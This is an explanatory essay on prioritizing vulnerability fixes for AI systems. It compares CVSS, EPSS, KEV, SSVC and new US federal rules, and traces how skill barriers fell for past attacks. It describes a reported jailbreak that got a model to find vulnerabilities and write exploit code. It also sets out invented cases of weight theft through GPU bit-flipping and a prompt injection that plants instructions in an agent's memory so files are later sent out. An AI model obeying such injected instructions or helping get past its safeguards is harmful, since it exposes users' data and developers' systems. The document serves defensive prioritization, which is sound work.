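# How to prioritize AI security fixes when an attack needs rare skill today but may become cheap

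## What developers have to rank, and why attacker skill matters

Vulnerability triage means deciding which security flaws to fix first, which to fix later and which to leave alone. Software companies have done it for decades because researchers, customers and their own staff report flaws faster than engineers can fix them. Developers of AI systems have to rank a wider mix of problems: ordinary software bugs, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, ways to steal or damage the model itself, and weaknesses in the software that lets a model act as an agent. Anyone who can copy a command from a web page can carry out some of these attacks, while only a few specialists have ever made others work. Developers have to decide how far the difficulty of an attack justifies leaving the flaw unfixed.

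The number of vulnerabilities developers have to rank grew sharply in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news article from KIberblick, gives counts of 100,222 from the security firm VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which had 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. Repair is slower, with organizations historically fixing between 6.6% and 27.1% of their vulnerabilities a month, according to *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026). Even if no new ones arrived, half of a backlog would remain after about two months at the faster rate and about ten months at the slower one.

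Attackers will never use most of the flaws in that backlog. VulnCheck finds that they use about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed steady even as the total has surged. A steady share still means that when the total doubles, so does the number of exploited flaws. The share is similar for flaws that AI tools discovered. Attackers had used 14 out of 1,061 of these, according to VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, which The Next Web reported. It is therefore reasonable to let most findings wait, and the hard part is picking the few that can't. *Ties at the Top* (2026), which compares ranking methods, assumes that an analyst has time for a fixed number of flaws and judges a method by whether the flaws that attackers later use are among them.

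### The basic rule

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner meant to prevent. The definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as flaws in code. An overly broad permission therefore counts, which matters for AI agents. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist for years without an exploit because nobody has done the work of developing one.

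Severity is how bad a flaw is by its own properties, apart from how likely anyone is to use it. NIST's entry for *likelihood of occurrence* describes a subjective estimate of the probability that a given threat "is capable of exploiting" a given vulnerability, so the attacker's ability is part of the definition. Risk combines severity and likelihood. NIST's entry for *risk* makes it a function of the harm an event would do and how likely the event is. One of the many versions in that entry adds that likelihood depends on how easy the exploit is and on how often attackers go after the target "at present", so using that version means assuming that today's attack rate is the right one to plan with.

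For someone with a list of fixes and too few engineers, risk turns into a ranking rule:

priority = (*r* × *H* × *T*) / *C*

Here *r* is the attack rate, the number of successful attacks per month that the fix would stop. *H* is the harm from one such attack, *T* is the number of months the flaw would otherwise stay open, and *C* is the cost of the fix. The top line is the expected loss that the fix prevents. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* ranks fixes by something close to the first term in that line, the rate of exploitation that each fix removes. *C* should include more than engineers' hours, since a rushed patch can break things. Hendrix and Faler list outages in a single week of November 2026 at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, which press reports linked to hurried patching.

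OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security, gives the example of $100,000 controls that would stop $2,000 of fraud a year and so take 50 years to pay for themselves. Over a five-year life, their priority under the rule is 0.1. They fail the test because any fix that scores below 1 costs more than it saves.

OWASP, though, doesn't divide by cost when it sets the order. It advises fixing the most severe risks first, because fixing lesser ones doesn't help the overall picture even when they are cheap to fix. That seems wrong as a general rule. Suppose a team has ten working days. One fix would take all ten and prevent $500,000 of expected loss, while five smaller fixes would take two days each and prevent $150,000 apiece. The team would prevent $750,000 of loss by starting with the fixes that prevent the most loss per day, compared with $500,000 by fixing the biggest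 risk first. OWASP's advice does guard against filling the week with trivial repairs because they are easy to close.

Attacker skill enters the rule through *r*. An exploit's skill barrier is the expertise, labor, money and access an attacker needs to make it work, and a high barrier keeps *r* low because few people can clear it. People easily confuse this barrier with the skill that attackers have. OWASP's likelihood worksheet includes a "skill level" factor that rises with attackers' skill, and so many people read it backwards that an editor on the old OWASP wiki had to explain, "This is not the level of skill needed to attack the application." The attack rate depends on both the height of the barrier and the number of people who can clear it and want to.

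The same worksheet averages eight factors, each scored from 0 to 9, so a large change in difficulty can have little effect on the result. One factor, ease of exploit, scores 3 for a difficult attack and 9 where automated tools exist. If someone releases a tool that automates a difficult exploit, that factor rises by six points but the average rises by only 0.75, and the bands for low, medium and high are each three points wide. In the product above, by contrast, ten times as many attacks means ten times the priority. Few teams calculate that product in full. Many use published aids that supply parts of it, such as CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10, and EPSS, an estimate of the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.

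### What a patch means for an AI system

Developers often can't remove a flaw from an AI system by replacing faulty code, as they can in ordinary software. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) sorts the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes and concludes that developers can patch many of them only in part, because they come from the way models learn and can persist from one version to the next. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, had earlier made a similar point about machine learning in general: patches often fix only part of a flaw, and they cost money or reduce performance. The ranking rule should therefore count only the attacks that a fix would stop.

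One kind of problem developers have to rank is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A developer can retrain the model to refuse, or retrain a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also writes that making any model fully immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so developers can expect to keep having new ones to fix.

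In that episode, the government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users for almost three weeks. Yet Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The episode shows the disruption that can result when, as Anthropic points out, developers have no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to deal with first and governments have none for when to step in.

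Flaws that expose a model's weights call for a different kind of repair. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. The weakness that exposes them may be in the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighboring row and flips bits there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) found in workstations and cloud servers, where a single flipped bit cut one image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used flipped bits on the same type of GPU to access other programs' memory and read out a language model's weights.

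Retraining the model does not prevent this. GPUHammer mainly recommends turning on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. Error correction slows machine-learning work by 3% to 10% and uses about 6.5% of the memory, and GPUBreach found two cloud providers that leave it off by default. A developer could also stop strangers from sharing a GPU with the model, or wait for memory chips with stronger protection. Not every GPU is known to be at risk. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on the A100, a data-center GPU with a different type of memory.

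The agent scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Flaws here are the most like ordinary software flaws, and developers fix them by changing code or removing permissions. MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, a guide to rating threats against AI agents, estimates that a configuration change or small code change takes between a few hours and a day, and that a significant change of architecture takes several development cycles.

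A fix also helps only the copies it reaches. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, a new classifier protects every user from the day it goes live. But a developer cannot recall open weights, which anyone can download, from all the machines that hold them. Even if it publishes a safer version, people who prefer the old one will keep it and can run it without a classifier. Error-correcting memory that a developer switches on after a thief has copied the weights likewise protects only the next model. Scaffold software on a customer's own machine stays flawed until the customer installs the update. In these last three cases *T*, the length of exposure, continues after the developer has finished its part.

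Some developers may never hear of the flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

### Four findings in one queue

Suppose a developer does have a working channel, and four reports arrive in the same week. All four are invented.

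- J is a jailbreak of a model that the developer runs on its own servers. It gets the model to help with cyberattacks. A specialist needed weeks to find it, and using it takes careful prompting and many retries. The fix is a retrained classifier, with more false alarms for honest users.
- W lets an attacker read the model's weights, but only from a program that runs on the same GPU as the model. The fix is error-correcting memory across all the developer's machines, or an end to shared GPUs.
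- S is a flaw in an agent that takes three steps to use. The attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection), gets the agent to save them in its long-term memory, and in a later session uses an overly broad permission to send private files out. The fix is a redesign of how memory and permissions work together.
- K is a missing login check in a web service that belongs to the agent software. The exploit is one line long and public, and attackers are using it. The fix takes an afternoon.

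The rule clearly puts K first because its attack rate is high, the developer can measure that rate, and the fix costs almost nothing. J, W and S have attack rates close to zero and expensive fixes.

Published guidance also tends to give lower priority to attacks that need more skill. The MAESTRO guide rates an attack that chains three or more vulnerabilities "Unlikely" and one with public exploit code that needs little skill "Very Likely". If S and K would both cause "High" harm on the guide's scale, developers must fix K within 24 hours or before the next release, and S by the end of the quarter. The draft criteria in Anthropic's post would lower J's rating twice, once for the skilled prompting it takes and once for the specialist knowledge needed to come up with it.

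It makes sense to fix K before J, W and S. But new findings like K arrive the following week, and they also go ahead of the other three. Waiting doesn't raise the rank of J, W or S, because nobody is attacking through them and so *r* doesn't change. They can stay last indefinitely, even though each week's decision looks right. Only harm could move them up. *H* for W may be enormous, because a developer can't get stolen weights back, but *r* is tiny, so the product of the two depends almost wholly on how somebody guessed *r*.

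In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks meant to hide objects from the US military's AI systems. They judged many of these attacks infeasible in the field, partly because they require so much knowledge. By contrast, Alina Oprea, a co-author of a NIST report on attacks against AI, said most of the attacks in that report are "fairly easy to mount" and need little knowledge of the system. The two assessments cover different attacks, so they may both be right, which suggests that a developer has to judge the skill barrier for each finding rather than assume that attacks on AI are generally hard or easy.

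Both are also judgments about one moment, and the rule has the same limit because it treats *r* as a constant. The skill barrier may fall while J, W and S wait to be fixed. The specialist who found J might post the prompt. The GPUBreach code is already online, which would save an attacker much of the work behind something like W. An AI agent might chain the three steps of S for someone who couldn't have planned them. In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned, in a post quoted by Computer Weekly, that AI was beginning to exploit old flaws at scale "when used by sufficiently skilled and knowledgeable individuals". By that account, attackers still need some skill, but those who have it can do much more with AI, which also raises *r*.

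A developer who waits for proof of such a change will probably get it from attacks. That may be tolerable for K, which takes an afternoon to fix. W could need months of infrastructure work, and a developer who starts only when the attacks begin will be exposed until that work is done.

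## How existing scores treat a difficult attack

Teams that don't estimate attack rates themselves usually start from a published score. The best known is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports security incident response teams, owns it and writes its rules. Versions 3.1 (2019) and 4.0 (2023) are both in use. Each includes a rating called Attack Complexity, which, despite its name, mostly doesn't cover how skilled an attacker has to be.

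### What CVSS measures

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines eight base metrics for rating a flaw. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity (protection from unauthorized changes) and availability. Four describe what an attack requires: a position from which to reach the system, privileges on it, a user's unwitting help, and the conditions rated under Attack Complexity. The eighth, Scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary into another component.

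Attack Complexity is rated Low or High based on "conditions beyond the attacker's control". An analyst should choose High if, for example, the attacker has to collect details of the target's configuration first, get into the network path between two machines, or exploit a race condition (a flaw that opens only when two operations coincide, so the attacker has to keep trying).

FIRST then excludes skill almost completely. Analysts must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and has advanced knowledge of the target. If an exploit works every time, the rating is Low, "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". An exploit that took the best team in the world a year to write would therefore be rated Low if it ran reliably. A High rating does imply some effort, but FIRST says in a footnote that it makes no comment on how much, so an afternoon's preparation and two years'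 preparation get the same rating.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the old Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only defenses built to stop attacks, such as address space randomization, which places a program's memory at locations attackers can't predict. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers obstacles that arise from how a system happens to run, such as race conditions. The split shows what kind of obstacle an attacker faces but little more about how hard it is to overcome. To calculate a score, version 4.0 puts flaws with neither kind of obstacle in one group and all others in a second. A flaw with both kinds scores only slightly lower than a flaw with one.

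Skill does affect the score through another metric, called Exploit Code Maturity in version 3.1 and Exploit Maturity in version 4.0, which describes the exploits that already exist. FIRST's reasoning is that easy-to-use public code adds unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers. The values in version 4.0 are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported. "Attacked" includes flaws for which somebody has made a toolkit, even a private one. This metric reflects commoditization, the change by which an attack that needed experts becomes a tool or service that others can use, but only after it has happened and someone has noticed.

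Often nobody fills in the metric. FIRST leaves that to the organizations that use the affected software, and vendors and public databases normally publish scores with only the base metrics. When the metric is blank, both versions assume the worst case. A published score therefore does not distinguish a flaw that nobody has ever exploited from one that criminals exploit every day.

### How much difficulty changes the number

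Take a flaw that anyone on the internet can reach without logging in and without a user's help, and that gives the attacker full control. K, the missing login check in the example queue, could be one. Version 3.1 assigns a weight to each rating and calculates two parts:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × *complexity*

The 0.56 is the weight for a High loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the three values of 0.85 stand for network access, no privileges and no user interaction. The weight for complexity is 0.77 if it is Low and 0.44 if it is High, so Exploitability comes to either 3.89 or 2.22. The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

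Low complexity: 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

High complexity: 5.87 + 2.22 = 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1

The difference moves the flaw from the "Critical" band to "High". The exploitation part of the score falls by 43%, but the whole score falls by only 17% because CVSS adds that part to a separate one for impact. Under the ranking rule, priority would fall in proportion to the attack rate. That can't happen in CVSS, where a flaw with full impact scores at least 6.0 even if the attack has high complexity and requires physical access to the machine, administrator rights and a victim's cooperation.

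Scores similarly compress the differences between large harms. W, the flaw that exposes model weights to a program on the same GPU, requires local access and low privileges, has high attack complexity, and affects only confidentiality. It therefore scores 4.7, or 5.6 if the analyst decides that the damage crosses a security boundary. Both scores are "Medium". The highest confidentiality rating is High, and FIRST's examples of it include the theft of an administrator's password. The theft of model weights can't be rated any higher, even though a developer has no remedy comparable to changing a password.

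Exploit Code Maturity multiplies the base score by a number between 0.91 and 1. The scores below are for the same network flaw, with the other optional metrics left at their defaults.

| Exploits that exist | Multiplier | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only in theory | 0.91 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Proof of concept | 0.94 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Code that works in most situations | 0.97 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
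| Reliable, easy-to-use automated tools | 1.00 | 9.8 | 8.1 |

When a difficult attack goes from a theory to a tool that anyone can run, its score in the table rises by 0.7. It still ranks below an easy attack for which nobody has written an exploit, which scores 9.0. A team that works in order of score would fix the easy attack's flaw first. That may sometimes be right, since someone could write the easy exploit tomorrow, but an increase of 0.7 is far too small to reflect how many more people can carry out the difficult attack once a tool exists.

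### The case against CVSS, and FIRST's reply

The weights 0.77 and 0.44 come from a committee's judgments of severity, not from counts of attacks. FIRST explains that the committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it reproduced those bands to within half a point. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) objects that the resulting algorithm has neither a formal nor an empirical justification. A Low-complexity attack is certainly easier than a High-complexity one, but multiplying by 0.77 or 0.44 also requires knowing how much easier.

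Mell, Spring and colleagues later tested the equation in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. They compared it with the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS and found that it matched them closely, though not perfectly. This answers part of the objection, because it shows that the formula fairly summarizes what its maintainers think. But the maintainers were judging severity, so the match isn't evidence of which flaws attackers will use. Version 4.0 relies on expert opinion more openly. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and derived the scores from the resulting order.

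In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether a high CVSS score predicts real attacks. They borrowed the case-control design that linked smoking to lung cancer, with a high CVSS score in place of smoking and exploitation, as recorded by the security company Symantec, in place of cancer. They drew samples from the US vulnerability database, a public archive of exploits and a collection of black-market exploit kits, controlled for software, year and type of impact, and repeated the sampling 400 times. Fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was about as good as choosing them at random. In the 2014 journal version, public exploit code was a better guide, and inclusion in a black-market kit was the best. This suggests that commoditization is a stronger warning than anything in the base score.

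"About as good as random" may be too harsh for the whole catalog of flaws. *Introducing EPSS v4*, from Empirical Security, the company behind EPSS, reports that a policy of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more selects 50.7% of all scored flaws and catches 74.6% of those that attackers use in the following 30 days. A random selection of the same size would catch about half, so the policy does roughly 1.5 times as well as chance. The two results can both be true, because popular software may attract both more attacks and higher scores. That would help CVSS across the whole catalog but not in a study that compares similar flaws.

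FIRST replies that people are using the score for the wrong purpose. In its user guide for version 3.1, FIRST (2019) writes that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, agrees in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". Jerry Gamblin, who leads a research team at Cisco, told CyberScoop that most complaints come from people who treat CVSS as a complete solution.

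The reply is fair to FIRST but doesn't help much in practice, because rules often rely on the score alone. Since 2007, the payment card industry's security standard has required merchants to show that they have no flaw scoring 4.0 or higher. The base score also partly reflects likelihood, because FIRST gives remotely exploitable flaws a higher score on the grounds that more people could attack them. A developer who multiplies a CVSS score by an estimated attack rate therefore counts ease of access twice. The three impact ratings are a better starting point for *H* in the ranking rule than the total score.

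### EPSS and KEV

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days, which CVSS mostly leaves out. It does not estimate how much harm exploitation would cause. A machine-learning model updates the estimates daily. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in the description, the CVSS ratings, online mentions and public exploit code.

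Fixing everything at CVSS 7 or above means fixing half of all flaws. EPSS version 4 catches about the same share of the exploited flaws by selecting only 6% of all flaws. About 47 of every hundred fixes it selects are for flaws that attackers go on to use, compared with 6 under the CVSS policy. Version 5 came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for it and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. The score is higher when a model ranks exploited flaws above the others, and random guessing would get about 0.025.

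The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since 2021, lists flaws that attackers have already used rather than forecasting which ones they will use. A listing is good evidence that a flaw needs fixing, but organizations are still slow to act on it. Tenable, citing Verizon's annual report on breaches, reports that organizations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. KEV provides no information about a difficult attack until somebody has carried it out.

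EPSS is the only one of these aids that makes a forecast, and its scores sometimes rise late. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* describes 21 KEV flaws that attracted enough attention to raise their scores only after CISA had listed them. A public proof of concept rarely moved the score much by itself. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation, cites two more analyses with similar results and adds that EPSS considers whether exploit code exists, but nobody checks that the code works. EPSS version 5 detects exploit code better, so the delay may now be shorter. The model is also trained on the behavior of past attackers, which is a poor guide if future attackers have new tools.

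A month is a short horizon for some of a developer's decisions. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that, among flaws that attackers eventually use, half are first attacked within 139 days of publication. Suppose that W has a 1% chance of exploitation in the next month and that the repair takes six months. If the monthly chance stays at 1%, the chance of exploitation during the repair is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. But the developer wants to know whether the monthly chance will stay at 1%, and a 30-day score doesn't predict that.

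Many of an AI developer's findings have no EPSS score, because EPSS only covers flaws with a CVE identifier, the public serial number for a known vulnerability. A flaw reported privately last week doesn't have one yet, and a jailbreak like J probably never will. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that EPSS version 2 applies much more narrowly than people might expect. EPSS mainly helps organizations decide which patches from other companies to install first. Developers ranking flaws in their own products need a different scale, and separate ones now exist for jailbreaks (Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS) and for AI agents (from OWASP).

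### SSVC and the question about automation

After criticizing CVSS, CERT/CC introduced an alternative in 2019 called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few questions and follows a decision tree, rather than a formula, to an action such as fixing the flaw immediately or deferring it. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), the questions commonly include whether anyone has exploited the flaw or published a proof of concept, whether the attacker gains partial or total control, how exposed the system is, and how its failure would affect safety or the organization's mission.

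The tree also depends on the organization's role. Software vendors decide whether to produce a patch, so they consider the effect on customers. Organizations that run software decide whether to install the patch, and they look more at exposure. An AI developer may need two trees, since it often runs its models on its own servers and also ships agent software to customers.

The SSVC question of whether a flaw is "automatable" comes closer to the subject of falling skill barriers than anything else in these systems. A flaw is automatable if an attacker can reliably automate the first four steps of an attack across many targets: finding the targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and making it work. CVSS 4.0 includes the same question as an optional extra, but FIRST specifies that the answer never changes the score.

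The question is useful because it is about what attackers could do, whereas KEV and Exploit Maturity depend on someone having already built or used an exploit. An analyst can answer "yes" on the day a flaw is reported, before any attack, if none of the four steps needs a person.

Whether an attack is automatable depends on whether one attacker's work can be repeated with little extra effort, not on how much skill it takes. A self-spreading worm is fully automatable even if only three people in the world could write it. An attack that any amateur could carry out isn't automatable if each victim needs individual attention. A developer can therefore use the answer to judge how bad things could get once the first expert has succeeded, but not how soon that will be.

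For S, the three-step attack on an agent, the answer today might be "no". The attacker has to find out what the agent reads, write instructions that the agent will store in its memory, and adapt the last step to the files that each victim's agent can open. Under CERT/CC's guidance, needing human direction at each target is a reason to answer "no". An AI agent that supplied this direction would change the answer to "yes" even though the flaw stayed the same. Because the answer can only be "yes" or "no", the developer would get no warning as the work gradually became easier, so somebody has to ask the question again to notice the change.

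### What US agencies changed in 2026

The automation question now has legal force in part of the US government. On June 10, 2026 CISA issued a binding order to federal civilian agencies, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), under which the deadline for a fix depends on four questions:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps of the exploit?
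- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

CyberScoop reports that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four criteria. They get more time for less serious flaws and can defer low-risk ones. CISA publishes its own assessment of the last three criteria for every CVE, so agencies mainly have to work out which of their systems are exposed.

The order revokes two older directives, as ExecutiveGov notes. BOD 19-02, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. BOD 22-01, from 2021, created KEV and required agencies to fix whatever was in it. The four questions that replace these directives do not include a CVSS score. CISA says it acted partly because AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs,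 so this concern is about speed as much as skill.

Agencies had until August 7 to update their policies and must apply the new deadlines from December 7, 2026. The order doesn't bind private AI developers directly, but it will affect some of them through FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) is making matching rules mandatory on the same day, and will revoke the certification of services that still don't follow them after March 7, 2027.

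FedRAMP goes further than CISA by requiring providers to assume that an exploit is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. A flaw like S, where an analyst could argue either way, would therefore count as automatable by default, which leaves less need to predict when AI will be able to do each step. But the rule also makes more findings urgent, and a team that can fix only a few will still have to rank them. I expect it to be most useful for catching flaws that somebody dismissed as too difficult without looking closely.

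While CISA was moving away from severity scores, NIST was cutting back on producing them. NIST used to analyze every entry in its National Vulnerability Database, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. On April 15, 2026, it announced that it would do this only for entries that meet certain criteria (NIST, 2026). According to AlgeriaTech, these are flaws in KEV, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as products with elevated privileges or control over networks. NIST aims to process KEV entries within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Everything else stays in the database with the label "Lowest Priority", though anyone can email NIST to request an analysis.

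The reason is the volume of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST analyzed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. At that pace, it could have analyzed well under half of the vulnerabilities made public in 2026 by mid-November. It has also moved its backlog of unanalyzed entries from before March 1 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

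NIST will also no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organization that submitted the flaw, often the vendor, has already provided one. If an AI developer publishes a flaw in an agent framework and the flaw falls outside NIST's criteria, its customers may see only the developer's own severity score, which includes the developer's judgment of whether the attack is complex.

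## How often rare attacks became common

A developer who correctly rates an attack as complex may find that the rating is wrong a year later. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) distinguishes commodified attacks, which use a mechanism that already exists, from attacks that need their own engineering. The skill barrier falls when an attack that needed engineering becomes available ready-made. Some famous attacks became available this way within weeks, while others have been public for years and hardly anyone uses them outside a laboratory.

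### Four barriers that fell

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the original encryption for Wi-Fi networks. In August 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that some WEP packets leak information about the secret key. Although finding this flaw took rare skill, exploiting it was mostly a matter of waiting. Within weeks, two programmers released AirSnort, a free program that worked out the key after collecting roughly five to ten million packets, which could take days on a quiet network. Better mathematical methods shortened the wait, and by 2007 researchers in Darmstadt needed less than a minute. Free programs with graphical interfaces, such as Gerix, later let people run the attack by clicking buttons.

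Publishing the attack removed most of that barrier, and packaging it as a tool removed the rest. No fix for WEP was ready in 2001. A replacement called WPA arrived in 2003, but many network owners were slow to switch. In 2005 thieves got into the retailer TJX's network through a store's Wi-Fi that still used WEP, and went on to steal the details of at least 45 million payment cards.

Metasploit, a free security-testing toolkit that HD Moore first released in 2003, made it routine to package exploits for other people to use. It separates an exploit from its payload, the program that runs once the exploit has worked. One expert can write the exploit, and anyone can then combine it with a ready-made payload. But *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that only 971 of 315,354 published vulnerabilities, or about 3 in 1,000, have Metasploit modules.

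Criminals built a market on the same idea. An exploit kit is a web page that tries several exploits on each visitor's browser, so its customers only have to bring visitors to the page. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, cost about $500 a month to rent or $1,500 a year to license. Most of the flaws it used already had patches, but in January 2013 it exploited a Java flaw a few days before Oracle fixed it. Russian police arrested Blackhole's author later that year. Other kits replaced it, then declined after about 2016 as browsers began to update themselves and stopped running Java and Flash. An attack that has become easy can therefore become hard again if developers remove what it exploits.

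In October 2010 Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. Many websites at the time encrypted only the login page. The browser then sent an unencrypted cookie that identified the user, and anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy it. Specialists had known this for years, and Robert Graham had demonstrated tools for it in 2007, but using them took some knowledge of networks. Firesheep listed the accounts of people nearby, and double-clicking one opened it. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day. The attack had only been awkward to carry out, so packaging it was enough to remove the barrier. The remedy, encrypting the whole site, had been available since the 1990s, but Facebook didn't make it standard for all users until 2013.

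EternalBlue, an exploit for the file-sharing service in Windows, was difficult to develop. Former officials told The Washington Post that the US National Security Agency had used it in secret for more than five years. Microsoft patched the flaw on March 14, 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit on April 14. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry worm used it to spread ransomware to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Many companies still hadn't installed the patch when the NotPetya malware used EternalBlue on June 27, 105 days after its release.

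How long a barrier has lasted is weak evidence of how much longer it will last. In March 2017, anyone estimating EternalBlue's attack rate from public evidence would have put it near zero. Tracking what ordinary attackers could do wouldn't have given a warning either, because the leak that followed didn't require anyone to become more skilled.

A defense usually existed before the mass attacks began, except in the first years of WEP cracking. Much of the damage came after the fix was ready but before people had adopted it. Agent software on customers' machines is subject to the same delay.

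### Two attacks that stayed rare

Rowhammer, the memory attack behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach, has been public since 2014, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Intel caused bit flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later Google researchers used it to take full control of a Linux laptop and published test code. Criminals have had more than a decade to adopt the technique, yet no widespread attack has come to light.

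One reason is that Rowhammer's results are unreliable. The bits that flip differ from chip to chip, so an attacker has to search each machine for useful ones. Memory makers also added defenses, and a bypass that researchers found in 2020 worked on 13 of the 42 modules they tested. Rowhammer also usually requires the attacker to be running a program on the target machine already. An attacker who can do that can often take over the machine through an ordinary operating system flaw, using an exploit that works almost every time.

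Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, had similar drawbacks. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. A wrong guess leaves traces in the processor's cache, and a program can read another program's secrets by timing its own access to memory. The attacker has to run code on the same processor, measure tiny timing differences despite a lot of noise, and work out where the secret is. A demonstration Google published in 2021 read about one kilobyte per second from a browser's memory. A successful attack only reads data and doesn't give control of the machine, and stealing a password by email is usually much easier.

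After Spectre was published, the security company Immunity put a working exploit for it into its commercial toolkit, and leaked copies turned up on a public malware-scanning site in 2021. No wave of attacks followed, as the exploit still offered most criminals nothing they couldn't get more easily in other ways.

The scarcity of known attacks may have other explanations. Spectre attacks might have become common if processor makers, browser developers and cloud companies hadn't spent heavily on defenses. Spies may also have used either attack without anyone noticing, since neither leaves much of a trace. Whether easier routes exist also depends on the target. If a developer has closed every ordinary path to its model weights, a hardware attack like W may be the best one left.

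### Why attackers keep using old exploits

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) offers a general explanation for why so many usable flaws go unused. Building an exploit takes a lot of work, while running an existing one takes almost none. An attacker who is making money from an old exploit therefore has little reason to build another until enough victims have patched the old flaw.

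In the model, an attacker earns *r* from each infected machine and can pay *C* to add a new exploit. (This *r* is income, not the attack rate in the ranking rule, and this *C* is the attacker's cost.) The new exploit would reach *M* machines that the old ones can't. Owners patch at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. The best time to introduce the new exploit is

*T*\* = (1/δ) × ln[*C*/*r* − *M* × δ/(λ + δ)]

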